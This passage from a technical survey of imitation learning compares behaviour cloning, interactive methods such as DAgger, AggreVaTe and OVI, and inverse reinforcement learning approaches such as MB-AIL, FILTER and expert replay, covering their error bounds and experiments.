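One known method brings C down to a constant. The *ρ-estimator*, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, compares policies in pairs over whole episodes:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\!\left(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}{\pi'(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}\right),\qquad \tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1}$$

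The method compares each policy π with the rival π′ against which it does worst, then selects the policy whose worst comparison is least bad. The function τ always lies between −1 and 1, so one recording counts for at most one vote, however low a probability a policy assigns to it. In the example of the two drivers, the bad hundredth drive now counts against the first policy as one vote instead of H penalties.

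It is hard to compute because the product ties all H steps together, so the objective no longer splits into small pieces, and each candidate needs its own search for the strongest rival. Trying every pair works for a handful of policies but is infeasible with a neural network, much as it is for STILE's tournament.

A fast substitute is also unlikely to be found. Rohatgi and colleagues study a very simple class of policies with only two actions, where the probability of the next action depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Log-loss training is provably efficient when this class contains the expert. They show that when it does not, a fast algorithm with a small C would also solve *learning parities with noise*, a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. In that problem, each example is a string of bits labelled by whether a secret subset of the bits holds an odd number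 of ones, and noise flips some of the labels. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a C that stays constant or grows like log H, although a factor of √H remains possible.

Rohatgi and colleagues reach some intermediate values of C by using more computation. They learn K actions at a time as a block, which reduces C to about H/K, again in a setting with only two actions, but the running time grows exponentially with K.

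Even the ρ-estimator only finds a policy whose episodes resemble the expert's about as closely as Π allows. It can't identify which of the learner's unavoidable mistakes are serious, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' argument for interaction still holds.

### Steering angles and joint torques

So far we have assumed that the learner can match the expert's action exactly. But when the action is a real number, such as a steering angle, a learned policy will essentially never do so.

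*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why continuous actions undermine the guarantees above for a deterministic expert. When a learner estimates a function with bounded slope from n exact samples, its typical error shrinks like 1/n, but its chance of being exactly right at a new point can remain zero. Measured by exact agreement, such a learner is wrong at every step, so q = 1 and a bound of R·q is useless. Rounding the angles to a grid restores exact matches, but the rounding errors can grow.

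What matters now is how the physical system responds to small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system *stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

A learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even in a setting that looks ideal for imitation, where the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In some systems that are stable both on their own and with the expert in control, the learner's error when it acts is at least about 1.05^H times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. If the error on the data falls like 1/n, where n is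 the number of recordings, every 14 extra steps double the number of recordings needed.

In the construction, the learner faces one of two systems and isn't told which. The expert never drifts in one particular direction, so the recordings look the same in both systems and don't show how to correct such a drift. Left alone, either system would recover. But the learner has to copy the expert in the directions the recordings do cover, and in the first system this cancels the effect that made drift die out. Suppose the learner responds to a drift of size x with a correction a·x. In one version of the example, each step multiplies the drift by |1.4 + a| in the first system and by |a − 0.9| in the second. Choosing a = −1.4 eliminates the drift in the first system but makes it grow 2.3-fold per step in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.25, still lets the drift grow by 15% per step in both,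 or about a thousandfold in 50 steps.

The result holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, even if it is also given the reward, as long as it returns a smooth policy that uses only the current state and whose randomness doesn't depend on that state. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor rises to 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and this applies to every kind of policy.

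Simchowitz and colleagues also ran behaviour cloning on their hard stable system. During training, the policy's error when controlling the system rose while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies. This is worrying for anyone who judges a cloned controller by its validation loss, although the researchers designed the system to be difficult. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with the horizon H on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. It is still unclear how common the bad cases are among real robots.

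Practitioners had already found ways around the problem, mostly for other reasons. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state once and then carries out its next several actions without observing it again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this removes the exponential growth if the system is stable by itself. In the hard example, the learner's constant corrections made the drift grow, but during a chunk the system's own stability shrinks it. The learner's error is then at most a constant, independent of H, times its error on the expert's data, and the chunks need not be long.

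The policy has to execute the chunk of actions it predicts, since predicting several actions and using only the first gives no such protection. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, even though the policy could see the full state.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy commands. A walking humanoid doesn't stay upright by itself, and systems like that need a different kind of recording. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out enough, and Zhang and colleagues give a simple way to spread them. While the expert is in control, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action before the robot executes it, and the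 recording keeps the action the expert intended. The system magnifies these disturbances in the same directions as it would magnify a learner's errors, so the recordings show the expert correcting the drifts that those errors would cause. Some episodes have to be recorded without disturbances, because otherwise the learner trains only on paths that the noise has shifted.

Adding noise while the expert demonstrates takes one round of data collection, and the learner never has to act during it. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, behaviour cloning with enough noise matched methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. However, the expert has to control a machine that the noise keeps disturbing. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real cliff road, noise strong enough to teach recovery might also send the expert over the edge.

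## What does asking the expert during training add?

Adding noise to an expert's actions teaches a learner to recover only from the errors that the noise causes. An interactive learner acts for itself during training and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, so the expert's answers show it how to recover from its own errors.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which later work still uses as its baseline. For a car, it would work like this:

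1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner drives with its latest policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
3. The learner adds the new labels to all the old data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, the learner keeps whichever policy did best on validation data.

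In early rounds, the expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps. This helps when a poor first policy gets stuck in one place, where the expert would otherwise keep giving the same label.

One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A human steered, and the learner was a simple linear controller that saw a 25 × 19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all alike and included no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15. But the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so falls during training did no lasting harm.

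In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policy also got stuck, but the expert labeled the correct actions for those situations, and the policy learned to escape. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a wrong guess affects only one input to the next guess: DAgger raised the share of letters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%.

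### How recoverability removes a factor of H

The performance difference lemma measures the imitation gap in the states the learner itself reaches, and those are the states DAgger labels. To turn a count of wrong actions into lost reward, the analysis also needs the recoverability, μ, at its worst over all steps, states and actions:

$$\mu=\max_{h,\,s,\,a}\Big[\,Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s))-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big]_+$$

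The + means that only losses count, so an action better than the expert's contributes zero.

Let ε_own be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert, averaged over the steps of its *own* episodes. Each term in the lemma is at most μ times the chance of disagreement at that step, so

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\mu H\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

Behaviour cloning's bound was εH², with ε measured in the expert's states. For the car with a wall along the road, μ is 1, so a 1% error rate over 100 steps loses at most 1 point. If the expert lost 5 points getting back on course after a slip, the bound would be 5 points. On the cliff road, μ is about 100, so the bound is all 100 points, and asking for labels doesn't improve on behaviour cloning's guarantee.

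DAgger still has to make ε_own small, which is awkward because the states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat this as a problem in *online learning*, where a learner commits to a policy π_i in each round and only then finds out that round's loss function, ℓ_i. Here ℓ_i(π) measures how badly π matches the expert's labels in the states that π_i reached. A *no-regret* method guarantees that

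$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)\;+\;\gamma_N$$

where γ_N, the average regret, goes to zero as N grows. The left side is the average error of the N policies, each in its own states. The minimum on the right, ε_N, is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. At least one of the N policies must do as well as their average, so its ε_own is at most ε_N + γ_N and its imitation gap is at most μH(ε_N + γ_N).

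Retraining on all the data in each round is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. About μH rounds are then enough to reduce the part of the gap due to regret to a constant number of points, if each round has unlimited episodes. With only a few episodes per round, the analysis requires on the order of μ²H² rounds. That would be about a million rounds for a kart lap of 1,000 steps with μ = 1, but 15 were enough.

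Without the convexity assumption, the no-regret guarantee can fail. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, study learners whose loss counts wrong actions, which is not convex. They construct a task, with an expert outside Π, where every policy the learner can pick has a loss of at least (H−1)/H in its own states. In hindsight, one fixed policy has an average loss of at most 1/2 on all the states collected, so the regret never vanishes. They fix this by drawing a new policy from Π at random at every step of an episode. The loss is then linear in the drawing probabilities, and no-regret methods work again.

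### Asking what a mistake costs

Training on labels treats all wrong actions alike, even when some are much worse than others. AggreVaTe, introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), keeps DAgger's loop but collects Q-values instead. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the learner tries an action at a random step of an episode, and the expert then takes over until the end. The reward from that step on is one noisy sample of the action's Q-value. Each sample takes half an episode of expert control on average, whereas DAgger gets a label from every step.

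*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that DAgger is the special case of AggreVaTe in which an action's cost is its distance from the expert's action. In general, AggreVaTe's gap is at most H(ε_class + ε_regret), where ε_class measures how well the best policy in Π does in the states collected. This term can be negative if some policy in Π chooses better actions in those states than the expert does. AggreVaTe can therefore learn to outperform its expert, whereas training on labels rewards only agreement with the expert.

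Li gives a complete guarantee for a version that receives exact Q-values. It assumes that Π contains the expert's policy and that an episode's total reward is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε after on the order of

$$\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes and A times as many Q-value requests, where A is the number of actions.

The learner keeps a weight on every policy in Π. In each of T rounds, it acts according to these weights up to a randomly chosen step, then requests the Q-values of all A actions in the state x_t it has reached. It then updates the weight ρ on each policy:

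$$\rho_{t+1}(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}Q^{\pi_E}(x_i,\pi(x_i))\Big),\qquad \eta=\sqrt{8\log|\Pi|\,/\,T}$$

The *exponential weights* method gives more weight to policies that would have chosen well in the states seen so far. It has a standard guarantee that, for any states, the average Q-value of the learner's choices is at most √(log|Π|/(2T)) below that of the best single policy in Π. The states are only a random sample, which adds an error of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/T).

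Because Π contains the expert's policy, the best single policy scores at least as well as the expert in these states. (Without realizability this step fails, and the guarantee fails with it.) So at a random step of its own episodes, the learner's choice is worse than the expert's by about √(log(|Π|/δ)/T) on average. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is H times this average:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}$$

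Setting the right side equal to ε and solving for T gives the number of episodes.

The gain over learning with no expert is large. Li cites a classical result that, in the worst case, reinforcement learning needs a number of episodes proportional to |Π|, provided the horizon and number of states are large enough. For a million policies, the expert's Q-values replace a factor of a million with its logarithm but introduce the extra H².

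### Do queries beat demonstrations?

Li's bound is much weaker than the guarantee for behaviour cloning. With a million policies, δ = 1%, H = 100 and a target gap of 0.1, it requires about 18 million episodes, ignoring constants, while the cloning bound for a deterministic expert requires about 185 recordings. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison shows only that the theory for AggreVaTe is loose, not that the algorithm learns slowly. Foster and colleagues note that existing guarantees show AggreVaTe is no worse than label-based methods but don't establish when it is better.

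Lower bounds are more informative here, and Foster and colleagues prove one with a very simple task. In driving terms, a drive starts on a rare road one time in n and stays there; otherwise it starts on the usual road. The two possible experts drive identically on the usual road, but on the rare road one always keeps left and the other always keeps right. Each wrong step loses 1 point and does no further harm, so μ = 1.

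After n drives, there is roughly a one in three chance that the learner has never seen the rare road. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses H points on each drive there, so the expected loss is on the order of H/n. Asking questions doesn't help, because the learner has no way to reach the rare road to ask them. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either. Behaviour cloning already matches this rate when one policy covers all steps, so no interactive algorithm can improve on it for every policy class.

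The next table shows how the guarantees grow with H when each step is worth up to 1 point. It assumes a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π and the same number of fully labelled episodes for both methods.

| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all steps | H | μH |
| A separate policy for each step | H² | μH |

Interaction improves the guarantee in the bottom row if μ is much smaller than H. After one mistake, a cloned policy may lose all the remaining reward, while a policy trained with DAgger has learned from expert labels in the states that follow and loses about μ. Foster and colleagues credit Rajaraman and colleagues (2020, 2021) with proving this difference between μH and H² for tabular problems. The difference is consistent with the 2020 lower bound that uses a dead state, because μ is about H in that problem.

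Foster and colleagues think their finding is important because nearly all practical systems belong in the top row. However, they expect interaction to help in practice in ways that this analysis doesn't cover, for instance when Π doesn't contain the expert's policy.

One of those ways is deliberate exploration. Suppose the usual road has a lay-by where the expert would keep to the same side as on the rare road. Neither possible expert ever pulls in, so recordings don't show which side the expert would choose there. DAgger never goes there either, because no policy in Π does. An algorithm that pulls in on purpose identifies the expert with one question. Foster and colleagues admit that such examples are contrived, but the examples show that DAgger can query the expert in the wrong places.

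The comparison also depends on which episodes count. The n above counts episodes in which the expert labels every step. In an appendix, Foster and colleagues let the learner choose when to ask and count only the episodes in which it asks at least once. Their task has m possible starting states, and each episode stays in its starting state throughout. The expert takes the same action in every state, except possibly one. Unless the number of episodes with feedback is at least on the order of m, the learner can lose about H/m. Behaviour cloning needs only a logarithmic factor more episodes than that.

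One label per episode is enough in this task because the expert repeats the same action throughout. So m labels can give as much information as m recordings, which contain mH labelled steps. The lower bound doesn't rule out a saving of a factor of H for someone who pays by the label, although the actual saving depends on the price of a label.

Li and Zhang count rounds as well as labels because a person can label a large batch in one sitting, but the learner can't continue until the batch is done. One of their algorithms needs on the order of 1/ε² labels and 1/ε² rounds to bring the average regret down to ε. Another needs the same order of labels but only about 1/ε rounds. At ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, the second needs 100 rounds instead of 10,000.

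### When to ask

In DAgger, the expert labels every state, including thousands of near-identical stretches of empty road when the task is driving. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for asking the expert only when the answer could change what the learner does.

The learner has a class F of models that predict how likely the expert is to choose each action. The *margin* of its current model f_t in a state x is the probability of the likeliest action minus that of the runner-up. Δ_t(x) is the largest difference in that state between f_t and any other model in F that is still consistent with the answers so far. The learner asks if

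$$\text{margin}(f_t(x))\;\le\;2\gamma\,\Delta_t(x)$$

where γ is a constant, equal to 1 if the models output probabilities directly. Suppose f_t gives braking 80% and accelerating 20%, a margin of 0.6. If the rival models differ from it by at most 0.1, the right side is 0.2. None of them would prefer accelerating, so the learner brakes without asking. If they can differ by 0.4, the right side is 0.8 and the learner asks.

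For a sequence of T separate decisions, Sekhari and colleagues bound the number of queries, up to logarithmic factors, by

$$\min_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\,T_\varepsilon+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}\cdot\mathfrak{E}}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

T_ε is the number of decisions on which the expert is nearly undecided, with a margin of at most ε. Reg is the regret of the method that fits the models, which is about log|F| when F is finite. 𝔈 is the *eluder dimension* of F, roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which no answer can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. If the expert's margin is always above 0.2, T_ε is zero at ε = 0.2, and the number of queries hardly grows however long training continues.

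Their imitation algorithm, RAVIOLI, has a bound of the same kind. Its T_ε counts only the undecided states that the expert's policy would pass through, not others the learner reaches. In tests on Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, RAVIOLI performed as well as algorithms that query passively, and it made far fewer queries.

These savings are compatible with Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because any of the m starting states in their task could hold the surprise, which makes the eluder dimension about m. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence on a quantity of this kind is unavoidable if the learner must also keep its regret low. Under their rule, the learner asks only when it is unsure of the expert's answer. A learner that is confident but wrong at the edge of a cliff will not ask, so safety needs other triggers.

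The same work finds that interaction can beat recordings by a factor exponential in H when the expert is *noisy*, meaning that it often gives an answer other than the one it considers best, and the learner is trying to match the noiseless version. For example, a corridor might have 50 junctions with two ways to turn, where one wrong turn ends the episode. An expert that turns the right way 60% of the time gets through the whole corridor about once in 120 billion attempts, so recordings contain almost nothing about the later junctions.

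An interactive learner can walk to the first junction it is unsure about, collect answers there over many episodes and follow the majority. About 350 answers per junction, or 17,500 in all, are enough to get every junction right with 95% probability. Sekhari and colleagues note that interaction has no such large advantage when the expert is noiseless. Foster and colleagues prove that interaction has no general advantage even for experts who randomise, but their learner only has to match the expert's actual performance, noise included, and in the corridor the noisy expert fails almost every time.

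### Representing the value instead of the policy

The comparison changes again if the expert's policy is much more complicated than the task requires. In another of Foster and colleagues' examples, an expert driver chooses among N streets. Half of them lead straight to the destination, and the expert picks one of those at random. The other half lead to a junction where only one turn is right. An interactive learner can pick any street at random, which takes it to the junction about half the time, and it only needs to ask for the right turn once. Within seven episodes, it has a 99% chance of reaching the junction and learning the turn.

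A learner with only recordings never sees the junction. If its final policy must belong to Π, which here contains only drivers who choose at random among half the streets, it needs on the order of N recordings to work out which half. This argument depends heavily on the restriction to Π, because a learner free to repeat the first street it saw in a recording would do perfectly after one demonstration. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated construction would make the restriction unnecessary.

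Viano and colleagues proved in 2026 that a similar separation holds against every offline algorithm, whatever policy it returns. Their learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's Q-function, but it may have no manageable class of policies that contains the expert's. In their two-step tasks, 𝒬 has only two members, yet any offline method needs on the order of X/ε recordings, where X is proportional to the number of states. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, solves these tasks with a single expert query outside the states the expert visits.

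OVI needs only action labels from the expert, not Q-values, and learns one step of the episode at a time. For step h, it runs the policies it has learned for the earlier steps and has the expert label the states it reaches. It then solves a two-player game. One player picks the function in 𝒬 that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, and the other shifts the learner's probability towards the actions that this function rates highly. Because the expert's true Q-function is in 𝒬, the true loss at that step must be small once no function in 𝒬 rates the expert's actions much higher than the learner's.

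Knowing the reward function alone would not be enough, even with interaction and only two steps, because it specifies which states give reward but not which actions lead to them. The expert's Q-function includes that information.

With total reward capped at 1, OVI's guarantee requires on the order of H⁵ log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴ queries, so halving the target gap ε multiplies the bound by 16. At H = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 10¹⁴ queries, ignoring the logarithmic factors. A variant reduces the query count to order H³ log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε², but not the amount of practice.

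In experiments, a simplified version needed very little feedback. On four standard control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave offline methods 10 recordings and interactive methods 10 rounds of labelling. The expert's network had 64 neurons per layer, and they varied the learner's from 2 to 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 but got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. On a synthetic task with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI closed the reward gap much faster than DAgger, although its episodes never came to resemble the expert's.

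## What does practising in the environment add, and what does it cost?

A learner that can't ask an expert can still try a policy in the environment, compare the resulting episodes with the expert's recordings, and adjust the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works this way.

### Imitation as a game

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as a game between two players. One player picks a policy π from Π. The other picks a reward function f from a class ℛ, looking for one under which the expert scores much better than the policy:

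$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal R}\;\big[\,J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi)\,\big]$$

The learner doesn't know the true reward, but the analysis assumes that ℛ contains it. The imitation gap under the true reward therefore can't exceed the largest gap under any f in ℛ. If that largest gap is close to zero, the policy is about as good as the expert, whatever the true reward is. GAIL, which used 25 million steps on HalfCheetah, is one way to play this game.

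Errors compound less because the comparison uses episodes that the learner produces. Behaviour cloning measures error in the expert's states, where the car on the cliff road has an error rate of only 1%. But the car's own episodes include the time it spends at the bottom of the cliff. A reward that penalises those steps gives a difference of about 37 points out of 100, which is the real loss. In general, if no reward in ℛ gives an average difference above ε per step, the imitation gap is at most εH, so the bound grows with H instead of H².

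This advantage matters less than it once seemed to, because Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the log loss also avoids the square when Π contains the expert's policy. Experiments also suggest this. On simulated walking tasks, cloning would have matched the expert with the 25 demonstrations that Swamy and colleagues provided, so they made the tasks harder by having the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones. The demonstrations had no such random actions. The learner then reached states that the demonstrations didn't cover, and practice became useful.

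### Fewer demonstrations, more practice

Practice can also reduce the number of demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that has a class 𝒫 of candidate transition rules as well as the reward class ℛ. With total reward capped at 1, their algorithm MB-AIL reaches a gap of ε with, up to logarithmic factors,

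$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\, d\,\log|\mathcal P|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{practice episodes.}$$

Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward, σ² is the same variance for the policies that matter in the analysis, and d is now an eluder dimension of 𝒫. Both counts fall as the task becomes more predictable.

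When the expert randomises, the bound on the number of demonstrations depends on log|Π| for behaviour cloning and on log|ℛ| for MB-AIL, where Π is the set of candidate policies and ℛ is the set of candidate rewards. A reward and a transition rule determine a best policy, so Π may need one policy for every pair. With a million candidate rewards and a trillion candidate transition rules, log|Π| would then be about 41 and log|ℛ| about 14, making MB-AIL's bound about a third of cloning's. MB-AIL needs demonstrations only to identify the reward, because the learner can find out the transition rule by practising in the environment.

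In each round, MB-AIL runs its current policy for one episode and updates the reward. It keeps every transition rule that explains the practice data nearly as well as the best one. From these, it chooses the rule and policy that together give the highest predicted reward. If the prediction is too optimistic, the next episode provides evidence against that rule.

This is consistent with Viano and colleagues' finding that the reward alone is not enough, because MB-AIL also assumes that 𝒫 contains the true dynamics.

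Learning the dynamics through practice can take a very large number of episodes. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and 100 steps, knowing the dynamics reduced the number of recordings from about 10 million to 1 million. Li and colleagues list an earlier algorithm, MB-TAIL, that achieves the same reduction without knowing the dynamics. Its bound on practice, ignoring constants, is about a trillion episodes for each available action. The true requirement may be much lower, but the bound illustrates how much practice it can take to learn the dynamics one state at a time.

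Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the practice needed, using a family of hard tasks built for the proof. The bound contains a factor of e^(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations. At N = 10 it is already below 0.0001, so the bound is of little use for a learner with more than a few demonstrations.

### A billion leaves

MB-AIL can use its candidate transition rules to compute where it can reach a reward. Many practical methods have no such model and search by trial and error after each reward update.

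A branching tree shows how much practice a learner can need. The learner starts at the root and goes left or right at each of 30 junctions, so there are 2³⁰ leaves, or about 1.07 billion. The expert always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf has any true reward. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that while the reward is still being learned, it can also give a point to another leaf, for instance because of how training initialised it. The learner gets no signal until it reaches a rewarded leaf, so it may have to try every leaf. At ten steps a second, that would take about a hundred years. The next reward update could then move the spurious point to a different leaf.

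Swamy and colleagues use a tree like this to prove that standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of A^H interactions, where A is the number of actions, to get within half of the best possible reward. Behaviour cloning would solve the same tree after one demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needs so many interactions here because the learner doesn't use the demonstrated route while it searches.

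The search is also unnecessary, as Ren and colleagues show in a short proof. Over K rounds, let f_k be the reward and π_k the policy in round k, and let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the π_k at random for each episode. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal R}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi_k)\big]\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_{f_k}(\pi_E)-J_{f_k}(\pi_k)\big]+\gamma_K H$$

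The first inequality holds because ℛ contains the true reward. The second holds if a no-regret method with average regret γ_K chooses the rewards. The remaining sum compares the learner with the expert under each reward f_k, so the learner never has to find the best policy for f_k. In the tree, going left earns as much as the expert, so the learner can ignore the spurious point.

### Starting practice where the expert has been

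Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by starting practice episodes in states from the demonstrations. Their algorithm, MMDP, learns a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. For step h, it places the learner in a state the expert visited at that step. The learner takes a random action, then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. After many trials, MMDP chooses the policy for step h whose results match the expert's as closely as possible under every reward in ℛ.

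In the tree, the learner starts at the expert's last junction, tries both turns and learns to go left. It then moves back one junction and does the same. With two turns at each of thirty junctions, this takes 60 attempts instead of a billion. A second algorithm, NRMM, learns one policy for all steps by starting from states the expert visited at random times.

For both algorithms, the number of interactions per round is at most on the order of

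$$\frac{H^3A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal R|}{\delta}$$

where ε is the training error for the round and δ is the probability of failure. This is polynomial in H because the learner only has to compare actions at one step at a time, with its later behaviour fixed. The bound is loose, though. To guarantee a gap of 0.5 in the 30-step tree, it allows more than 300 billion steps per round even without the logarithm, which is worse than trying every leaf. The advantage over exhaustive search appears in longer tasks: at H = 100, the same formula gives about 10¹⁵ steps, while the tree has about 10³⁰ leaves.

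If practice starts only from the expert's states, the imitation gap can again grow as εH². Suppose a car on a cliff road with 100 bends slips 10% of the time at the first bend and never anywhere else. If practice starts equally often at every bend, only one episode in a hundred includes the first bend, so the average loss in practice is about 0.1 points. Every real drive starts at the first bend, so the average loss in real drives is 10 points.

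Practice from the expert's states can still improve on cloning. Swamy and colleagues describe a three-lane road where the expert stays in the middle lane and only the bottom lane is bad. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step has a 10% chance of drifting down a lane, and its later policies go straight. Cloning copies the expert's first action and keeps the car in the middle lane, so the car loses about 10 points on average over 100 steps. MMDP tries out the first action together with the flawed second step, so it learns to move up a lane first, which makes the drift harmless, and the car loses nothing.

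Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of start. With probability α, an episode begins in one of the expert's states, and otherwise it begins where episodes normally do. The idea is that the expert's states make good behaviour easy to find, while normal starts expose mistakes that would compound. The guarantee is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\min\big(\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}H^2,\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}H\big)$$

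where the two errors are the learner's training errors from the expert's states and from normal starts. This is weaker than it looks, because a low error on the mixture doesn't ensure that either of these errors is low. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove much more.

FILTER was tested on three simulated walking and running tasks and two maze tasks with a four-legged robot, with ten runs per method. On four of the five tasks, it found strong policies significantly faster than the same method without expert starts. An even mix of expert and ordinary starts (α = 0.5) worked best for walking and running, perhaps because the learner also has to get up to speed from a standstill. Using only expert starts (α = 1) was better in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

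Ren and colleagues note that the strongest maze results came from also training on the expert's recorded actions, so these results don't show that expert starts are enough by themselves. In their own tests on large mazes, FILTER earned no reward without those actions.

FILTER also needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used a cloned policy to bring the learner to its starting point when resets were unavailable, but this gave no observable benefit on Humanoid, where the cloned policy was poor.

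### Using the recordings during practice

Mixing the expert's data into training also reduces the search. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draw batches from it to improve their estimates of Q. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) fills half of each batch with transitions from the demonstrations. The learner can then discover which states have high reward without first reaching them.

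They also change how the algorithm estimates the value of the next state, s′. It normally uses the action ã that the current policy would take there, which may be a bad one early in training. For states in the demonstrations, they combine it with the expert's recorded action, a_E:

$$V(s')=\alpha\log\!\Big(e^{Q(s',a_E)/\alpha}+e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\alpha}\Big)$$

Here α is a temperature, unrelated to FILTER's α. With α = 1, if the expert's action has a Q-value of 10 and the policy's has 4, the estimate is almost exactly 10. The standard method would use 4 plus a bonus for randomness, and so underestimate the value of the expert's states.

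Each round of training used 5,000 steps to improve the policy and another 10,000 to update the reward. The next table shows the total number of steps, of both kinds, that the learner needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance. "More than" means the run ended before the learner reached that level.

| Task | Standard method | With expert replay | With expert replay and the new value estimate |
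|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | More than 3.0 million | 2.1 million | 0.3 million |
| HalfCheetah | 5.0 million | 4.5 million | 2.7 million |
| Walker2d | More than 6.6 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million |
| Ant | More than 4.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.8 million |

Filling the batches entirely with expert data worked worse than splitting them evenly between expert and learner data. Wu and Choudhury suggest that without examples of the learner's own behaviour, nothing lowers the estimated value of bad states.

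Expert replay doesn't fully solve the tree problem. Even if the leftmost path has a high reward and the others have low ones, a standard algorithm may still try the others before learning that they are worse. Wu and colleagues therefore use *pessimistic* value estimates, which rate an action as bad unless there is evidence in the data that it is good. These estimates come from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner can't test its guesses and has to stay close to its data. In the tree, the learner gives turning right a low value without trying it. Unlike an offline learner, it still practises and adds those episodes to its data, so it can learn to recover from small mistakes.

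They counted the rounds until the learner held 90% of expert performance for five rounds in a row. On Hopper, this took 99 rounds with the offline algorithm CQL and 148 with expert replay alone. The corresponding counts were 48 and 92 on HalfCheetah, 107 and 597 on Walker2d, and 52 and 113 on Ant. The choice of offline algorithm matters, though, since two of the four they tried were slower than expert replay on HalfCheetah. In a small maze, CQL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for expert replay alone.

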